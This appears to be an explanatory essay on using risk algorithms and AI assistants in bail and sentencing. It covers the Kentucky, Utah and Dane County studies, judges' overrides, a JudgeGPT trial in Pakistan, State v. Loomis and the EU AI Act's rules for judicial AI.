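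But knowing what changed the sentence doesn't justify the change. The burglar may want to know why unemployed people should serve two more months, and running the file again won't tell him. A judge can at least try to answer, and an appeal court can reject a bad answer. Her stated reasons are useful even if they don't fully explain her decision, because they commit her to a principle that others can test. An agency could publish a similar defence of its algorithm if it knew what the algorithm was doing.

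An explainable rule may also perform less well. The logistic regression in the New York bail study, whose weights anyone can read, achieved about four-fifths of the more complicated model's improvement. A court could reasonably give up the remaining fifth for a rule it could explain to defendants.

Morin-Martel (2023), in *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges' trustworthiness*, would choose accuracy over fair procedure when the two conflict. He starts from a theory that values fair procedure apart from the result and defines it as respect, neutrality, trustworthiness and giving the defendant a voice. He argues that an algorithm like the New York one could make judges more trustworthy, as long as they still make the final decision.

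Part of being trustworthy is being competent at what others rely on you to do. People often give too little weight to statistics and too much to vivid details, such as a defendant's lack of eye contact, so consulting a good algorithm might make a judge more competent. Morin-Martel also discusses "rich" trustworthiness, the ability to signal accurately what others can and can't rely on you for. A judge who used an algorithm because she knew she was bad at estimating risk would show some of this ability.

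This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that caring about procedure always means preferring an unaided judge. It applies best to bail, where a court can check whether predictions improve.

### What the public thinks

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, tested how Americans see judges who use AI tools. They recruited 900 people online for a study of bail and another 900 for a study of sentencing, with about 300 Black, 300 Hispanic and 300 white participants in each. Each participant read one of three short descriptions, chosen at random, in which the judge relied fully on expertise, used an AI tool along with expertise, or relied fully on the tool.

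Participants then picked words to describe what they had read. Positive words such as "honesty" counted as 1, neutral words as 0 and negative words such as "biased" as −1. Participants also rated legitimacy and procedural justice, meaning the fairness of the process, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| The judge relied on | Words, bail | Words, sentencing | Legitimacy, both studies | Procedural justice, both studies |
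|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6.97 | 7.41 | 3.32 | 3.44 |
| Expertise and the tool | 5.81 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| The tool alone | 2.08 | 0.81 | 3.14 | 3.21 |

On every measure, participants liked expertise alone most and the tool alone least. The differences in word scores are large, and people disliked reliance on the tool more at sentencing than at bail. The ratings differ only slightly, by at most about a quarter of a point. One reason may be that many of the rating questions were about judges in general, and a short story about one judge is unlikely to change someone's opinion of them all.

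According to the article's abstract, Black participants saw AI-augmented decisions as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did. The detailed results support this only for sentencing by the tool alone, where Black participants' average procedural justice rating was 3.49, compared with 3.21 for white and 3.09 for Hispanic participants. For bail decisions by the tool alone, Black participants gave the lowest average rating of the three groups, 3.09. The groups hardly differed when the judge combined the tool with expertise.

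These ratings are evidence about legitimacy for two reasons. Courts depend on people obeying them, and Morin-Martel cites studies in which defendants were much more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they thought the process was fair. Participants may also be noticing a real fault. One wrote that AI "does not allow for decisions based on mitigating or aggravating circumstances", which would be a serious defect in any sentencing system.

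But that participant's claim is true of some systems and false of others, and an opinion based on a mistake is weak evidence that a system is illegitimate. The study also didn't ask how accurate participants thought the tool was. Someone who assumed that it made more mistakes than the judge may have objected to those mistakes rather than to the use of a machine. Taylor's example of Judy and Joe avoids this problem by holding accuracy equal. Finally, the participants were only reading about a judge, and a defendant awaiting sentence who had heard that the local judge was harsh might feel differently.

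People can prefer the worse method. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective algorithm for locating defective water pipes, went back to human choices, and found far fewer. The city had to deal with the residents' distrust, but that distrust didn't make the human choices better. Distrust can also fade, and The Regulatory Review suggests that people may one day demand decisions by artificial intelligence.

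### A bar, a cost or a requirement

Suppose a court sentences 1,000 burglars a year. On average, its judges give them two months more than they deserve, and an algorithm would give them only one month more. Suppose everyone accepts these figures. What should the court do if it also values the way judges decide?

A standard could treat the right to a human decision as a bar to replacement. The judges would then stay however much better the algorithm was, and the burglars would serve 1,000 more undeserved months every year than they would under the algorithm. A defender of the bar might say that being sentenced by a machine is a wrong that no shorter sentence can make up for. But if the right exists for the burglars' benefit, each of them should probably be free to give it up in return for a shorter sentence.

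The court could instead weigh the loss of a human decision against the algorithm's benefits. If burglars would on average accept two extra weeks in prison to have a judge hear them, the algorithm would still be better, because it saves each of them a month. If the judge's condemnation were also worth another three weeks per case to victims and the public, the judges would be better. Nobody has measured these values, and Taylor doesn't say how much the condemnation is worth. The answer could also vary with the crime, since few people need a judge to express the community's outrage at a petty theft.

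Or the court could set requirements that an algorithm must meet before it replaces a judge. Taylor's principle of public control is one such requirement, and a court might add a hearing, reasons and a way to correct errors. Meeting these requirements might make the sentences slightly worse. If an explainable version of the algorithm kept only four-fifths of the improvement, as in the bail study, it would spare the burglars 800 undeserved months instead of 1,000. But if the court required the decision-maker to be a fellow citizen, no algorithm could qualify, so the requirement would amount to a bar on algorithms.

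The argument from condemnation is a poor basis for a bar in this example. Taylor compared judges whose sentences were equally good, and here the algorithm's are better. If a sentence is a public statement of how wrong the crime was, one that is two months too long overstates the man's guilt. The judge may mean that statement more sincerely than the algorithm could, but it would be false, and he would serve two extra months because of it.

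## When the algorithm advises and the judge decides

Most courts that use an algorithm leave the final decision to a judge. If the algorithm recommends ten months, the judge can still give eight or twelve. This seems to get around the lack of a performance standard, because even if nobody can tell which sentence is right, the court can at least leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

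Ryberg replies that keeping the judge only changes what has to be compared. Advice is pointless unless it changes some decisions, so a court still has to ask whether judges who receive it decide better than judges who don't. Suppose a judge would have given a burglar eight months on her own, but gives him six after reading the recommendation. The advice helped only if six months is the better sentence, and the court would need to know the same thing if the algorithm had set the sentence itself. A court still faces this problem after it adopts a tool. Some commentators describe the use of risk assessment in American states as an experiment, but without a standard of success, nobody can tell whether it has worked.

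A judge loses nothing by hearing an algorithm's advice if she can tell good advice from bad and follows it only because it is good. Studies of bail suggest that many judges meet neither condition.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) distinguishes between the predictions and the recommendations that a tool can give a judge. A prediction might be "this defendant has a 30% risk of missing court or being arrested again", while a recommendation might be "release him without money bail". Someone has to choose a threshold or some other rule to turn a prediction into a recommendation, and many different rules are compatible with the same prediction.

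The PSA includes such a rule. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own Decision Making Framework, which turns them into advice on release, bail and monitoring based on local circumstances and values. The judge receives the scores and the advice in one document, so she sees the statistics together with advice that reflects the jurisdiction's view of how serious different errors are.

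Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky to test whether recommendations affect judges' decisions apart from the information they convey. Before June 2011, the state's judges received each defendant's predicted risk but no recommendation. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail if the defendant's score was low or moderate. They received no recommendation for high scores. The predictions stayed the same, so if recommendations influence judges only by informing them, their decisions should not have changed.

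Albright compared the change for low and moderate scores with the change for high scores over the same period. She also compared defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high with those just above it. Because other things already differed at that cut-off before June 2011, she subtracted the gap before that date from the gap after it. By both methods, the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by about 50%. Across all low and moderate scores, the rise was 10 to 15 percentage points.

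Her explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from some of the blame for a bad outcome. If a judge releases a man who then attacks someone, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, and part of the blame falls on the legislature. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as a sign that the legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and deferred to it. In either case, they changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants.

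A bad recommendation can also influence judges. Albright cites an earlier study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Judges gave longer sentences when the mistaken figure was too high and shorter ones when it was too low.

Kentucky judges also followed the algorithm's recommendation unevenly. Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The gap between the two groups widened even though the algorithm gave the same advice about both.

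### When judges override the algorithm

Leaving the final decision to a judge is supposed to help when she has information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better.

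"Worse" has a precise meaning in this study. Let *M*<sub>judge</sub> be the share of the defendants a judge releases who then miss court or commit a new offence, as far as arrests reveal it. Let *M*<sub>algorithm</sub> be the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. The judge's overrides made things worse if

*M*<sub>judge</sub> − *M*<sub>algorithm</sub> > 0.

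Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them misbehave, a rate of 20%. If 12 of the 70 lowest-scoring defendants would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is about 17%, and the judge's overrides added about 3 percentage points. The comparison holds the release rate fixed so that a lenient judge doesn't look worse because she releases more people. Some of the 70 lowest-scoring defendants were in jail, so Angelova and colleagues used the records of more lenient judges to estimate what they would have done, much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

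On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

The more skilled judges differed from the less skilled ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They did not override it more often, or for defendants with different records. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

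A court would have trouble identifying the skilled 10% of judges in advance, because they were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. To let only skilled judges override the algorithm, the court would have to track each judge's results over many cases.

The measure leaves out any other aims a judge may have. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets judges consider a defendant's characteristics only as evidence of risk. They also found similar results when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In a draft of the study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) considered whether the judges who seemed less skilled were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. They found that these judges instead widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved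 the same way, while the skilled judges narrowed it.

These replies make the finding strong for a court whose only legal aim is to prevent misconduct. The study also takes each judge's release rate as given, so it can show that a judge released the wrong 70 people but not whether she should have released 70 or 90.

### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone. Ryberg asks how judges with advice compare with judges without it. Researchers can answer that question more directly by randomly deciding when a judge sees the advice.

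The first such trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. The PSA had no clear effect on errors in predicting who would reoffend, but the evidence is narrow because only one judge took part. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, which makes the change in Kentucky look large.

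Imai and colleagues analysed a second trial, in four counties of Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there make the first bail decision without a hearing, from a file containing the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account. They can also look up the defendant's criminal record. In the trial, judges received the PSA as well for a randomly chosen half of the defendants.

The judges were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of the cases without the PSA, they required cash bail although the tool would have recommended release without it. When they could see the PSA, this fell to 46.1%. Overall, the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail rose from about 18% to about 24%. (Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an earlier charge.)

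The advice made judges somewhat more lenient, but the trial's raw figures don't show whether that was an improvement. It depends partly on what cash bail does to the people who get it. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types:

- A "safe" defendant would not be arrested again, with or without cash bail.
- A "preventable" one would be arrested again only if released without it.
- A "hopeless" one would be arrested again either way.
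- A "backlash" one would be arrested again only if the court imposed cash bail, perhaps because a spell in jail cost him his job.

An ordinary risk score estimates only what happens if the court releases the defendant, so it doesn't show how much bail would reduce the risk. Suppose two men each have a 40% risk if released. Cash bail would cut the first man's risk to 5% and the second man's to 35%. A judge relying on the score would have the same reason to impose bail on both, although it would do far more good in the first case.

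Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would take both outcomes into account. They haven't built such a score, but they show how to evaluate decisions using both outcomes.

### How the ranking depends on the costs

The method gives every combination of decision and outcome a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is. It can then estimate the average utility of decisions made by judges alone, by judges with the algorithm, and by the algorithm alone.

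In the simplest version, the arrest of a person released without cash bail has a cost of 1. Imposing cash bail has a cost of *c*, and an arrest that follows cash bail has a further cost of *k*, between 0 and 1. Let *p*₀ be the probability of an arrest if the court releases the person, and *p*₁ the probability if it imposes cash bail. Release then has an expected cost of *p*₀ and bail has an expected cost of *c* + *k* × *p*₁, so bail is better when

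*p*₀ − *k* × *p*₁ > *c*.

If *k* is 0, a crime committed after the court imposed bail doesn't matter, so the rule is to impose bail whenever the risk is greater than *c*, as with an ordinary risk score. If *k* is 1, a crime is equally bad whatever the court did, so bail is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than *c*.

An invented example shows how much depends on these numbers. Of 100 people in one group, 40 would be arrested again if released and 35 if they had to pay bail. In another group of 100, the figures are 25 and 5. A judge alone imposes bail on everyone. The algorithm alone imposes it only on the first group, which has the higher risk. A judge with the algorithm's advice imposes it only on the second group. The table gives the total loss from each way of deciding, and the lowest is best.

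| Cost of bail (*c*) | Cost of an arrest after bail (*k*) | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 60 | 55 | 70 |

Each of the three is best in one row, although everyone's decisions and behaviour are the same in every row. A statistician could not tell a court which is best until the court supplied *c* and *k*.

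Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, a penalty for passing over an option under which the person would not have been arrested. If *r* is its weight, the condition for imposing bail in their model becomes

(1 + *r*) × (*p*₀ − *k* × *p*₁) > *c* + *r* × (1 − *k*).

A court that adopts a penalty for regret in order to jail fewer people could end up jailing more, depending on *k*. With *c* at 0.2 and *k* at 0, raising *r* from 0 to 1 lifts the risk needed for bail from 20% to 60%, because regret penalises needless bail. But if *k* is 1, the same change halves the reduction in risk that bail has to achieve, from 20 percentage points to 10, because the court also regrets releasing people whom bail would have stopped.

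### What the Utah estimates rest on

To estimate these costs from real cases, the researchers need to know how likely each defendant was to be arrested under both decisions, though each received only one. They proceed in four steps:

1. They fit one model that predicts the judges' decisions from the file and another that predicts new arrests after each kind of decision.
2. They use these to estimate every defendant's risk with and without cash bail, and correct the estimates with the outcomes of people who actually received each decision.
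3. They note what the judge or the tool decided in each case.
4. They apply the utilities and take the average.

The main assumption is that the judges knew nothing relevant that the researchers didn't. This is usually hard to believe, but it is more plausible in Utah, where there was no hearing and the researchers had the whole file, including the officers' accounts, which they summarised with a language model. A judge might still have recognised a name from an earlier case. The estimate for the algorithm alone depends on this assumption. The comparison between judges with and without the PSA doesn't need it when the choice is only between cash bail and release, because random assignment makes the two groups of cases comparable.

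The method also restricts the values a court can assign to outcomes. Suppose that 30% of a group would be arrested again if released and 20% if they had to pay bail. The share of preventable defendants could be 10%, with no backlash, or as much as 30%, with a 20% backlash. Data cannot determine the split because no defendant receives both decisions. Imai and colleagues therefore allow only utilities that add one value for the outcome under release to another for the outcome under bail, so that the split makes no difference. A court that thought it especially wrong to turn a harmless person into an offender could not add an extra penalty for doing so.

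In the Utah results, judges did better with the PSA under a wider range of other settings as the loss assigned to cash bail rose, as expected, since the PSA made them more lenient. A little regret widened the range further, but additional regret had less effect. Imai and colleagues also fitted a short decision tree that chose the best decisions for each set of utilities. How often it imposed bail depended heavily on the settings. With a little regret, for example, it recommended cash bail much less often once missed court dates after bail counted as a loss.

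Imai and colleagues leave the choice of utilities to the decision-makers, and say that a real application would require eliciting those utilities carefully. This is the right division of labour, but it means that even a well-run trial of 9,855 cases shows only under which values Utah's judges decided better with the PSA.

### Judges who change during a trial

Both trials randomised by defendant, so judges saw the PSA in some cases and not in others. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this can distort the results, because a judge's response to advice may depend on how often she sees it.

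A trial measures how a judge reacts to a tool given the trial's mixture of cases and warnings, and she may react differently once the tool is in general use. Suppose she starts to follow the tool only once she has seen it in more than 60% of her recent cases. In a trial that shows it in half of them, she never follows it, and the researchers conclude that it has no effect. The county then provides it in every case, and she follows it every time. Raji and Liu describe two other ways the trial's design could matter. A judge may stop responding if the tool labels too many people high-risk, or lose trust in it after seeing its mistakes.

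*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. The researchers in Dane County checked whether seeing the PSA in one case affected the judge's later decisions. They found no sign that it did, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

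Wang and Baiocchi would measure several effects separately. The immediate effect is the change when a judge first sees advice, and the habituation effect is the further change as she gets used to it. Together they make up the global effect, which is the difference between always having the advice and never having it. Suppose a new tool at first prevents three needless detentions per hundred cases because the judge checks its advice against the file. A year later she has stopped checking, which adds five needless detentions per hundred. The global effect is two more needless detentions per hundred cases, but a short trial would have shown only the initial improvement.

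They also define a skilling effect as the difference in performance between a judge who has lost a tool she relied on and a judge who never had it. This effect should matter to a court that wants judges who can disagree with the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by giving some judges the tool throughout and others never, while the rest gain or lose it at different times. The Dane County trial could not do this because it had only one judge. Their design can produce less precise results than simpler ones, so it may require many judges. Researchers would still have to decide which outcome to measure.

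### A language model for judges in Pakistan

The design problem is different for tools that write text, because judges can use them for many tasks. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant built on a language model and on Pakistan's statutes and court rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

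Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. They also used it differently, more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where a false answer is harder to catch. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

To check whether working faster made the judges' work worse, Mehmood and colleagues measured appeals, which fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing, which rose slightly. They also found little sign of new bias in how judges wrote about religion or gender. This is good evidence that the assistant did no obvious damage, but weaker evidence about whether the decisions were right. People appeal when they can afford to and expect to win, and a clearly written opinion may persuade someone to accept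 a wrong decision. If judges gave every burglar a sentence that was a year too long but in line with what higher courts usually approve, the appeal rate might not change.

The trial measures efficiency much better than it measures justice. Its evidence on efficiency may be reason enough to use the assistant in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and more than two million pending cases, as long as judges mainly use it to draft and summarise. That evidence would be a weaker reason if judges began asking the assistant how long a defendant's sentence should be.

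### What the law requires

The best-known American ruling on algorithmic advice at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the developer of COMPAS kept the tool's workings secret.

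The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. She may consider them when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as the scores don't determine her decision. She must also explain what other factors support the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must include several warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

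The first two limits are hard to separate in practice. If a judge concludes partly from a score that a man can't live safely in the community, the score has helped send him to prison. Requiring judges to name other factors does little to prevent this, since a judge can nearly always find something in the file that supports her sentence. The Kentucky judges changed their decisions although they had the same facts as before, and each could presumably have justified the new decision from those facts.

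The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach by other means. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. According to its preamble, a human must still make the final decision. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. The systems must also be appropriately accurate, and developers must declare how accurate they are. Anyone significantly affected by such a system can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

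These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, including those for courts, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A ban in force since February 2025 already prohibits anyone in the EU from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

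Neither *Loomis* nor the Act defines a good judicial decision. The Act's accuracy requirement comes closest, but it doesn't specify what a sentencing algorithm should be accurate about, so a developer could declare a high rate of agreement with past sentences, however harsh they were. Both protect the judge's power to disagree with the algorithm, but neither tests whether she uses that power well. The Act warns about judges who rely on a system too much, whereas most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied relied on the algorithm too little, at least by the standard of preventing misconduct.

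The rules are still useful. A secret tool with unknown errors is dangerous under almost any standard, and a defendant who gets reasons can challenge them. But a court could follow all of the rules and still not know whether the advice had improved its sentences.

### What the judge can correct

Suppose a tool's developer measured only missed court dates and new arrests, and ignored what jail does to a defendant's family. People who defend human oversight would expect the judge to take that effect into account, but her ability to do so depends on what information she can see.

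The judge can take a value into account when it depends on a fact in the case before her. If a defendant has small children and nobody else to look after them, she can release the defendant despite a high score. She can also correct the mistake if the tool used the record of someone else with the same name. If the tool reports a probability, she can decide that 35% is too low a risk to justify jail, whatever the county's framework recommends.

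The judge can do much less about a fault that affects all the scores. She may know that the police make more arrests in one neighbourhood, but not how much of a particular man's 35% risk score is due to that. She also can't work out whether bail would reduce his risk, either from a score for his risk if released or from her own cases.

Even a good correction may count against a judge. Suppose the algorithm would release 80 of 100 defendants, 8 of whom would miss court. The judge also releases 80, but she jails five people the algorithm would release, each with a 10% risk of missing court, and instead releases five mothers, each with a 30% risk. On average, 9 of her 80 will miss court, so her rate is 11.25% and the algorithm's is 10%. She did worse by the measure used in the study of overrides, and a court that reviews its judges by their rates of misconduct will tell her to stop making such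 swaps. But her decision may still have been better, if keeping five mothers with their children was worth one more missed court date and the jailing of five people who were less likely to miss court.

Another judge may never make such a swap, in which case a mother's chance of going home depends on which judge she gets. A legislature that wanted every court to consider children could write this into the rule that turns scores into recommendations, and change the measure courts use to review their judges. It would then have to specify how many missed court dates to accept to keep one family together.
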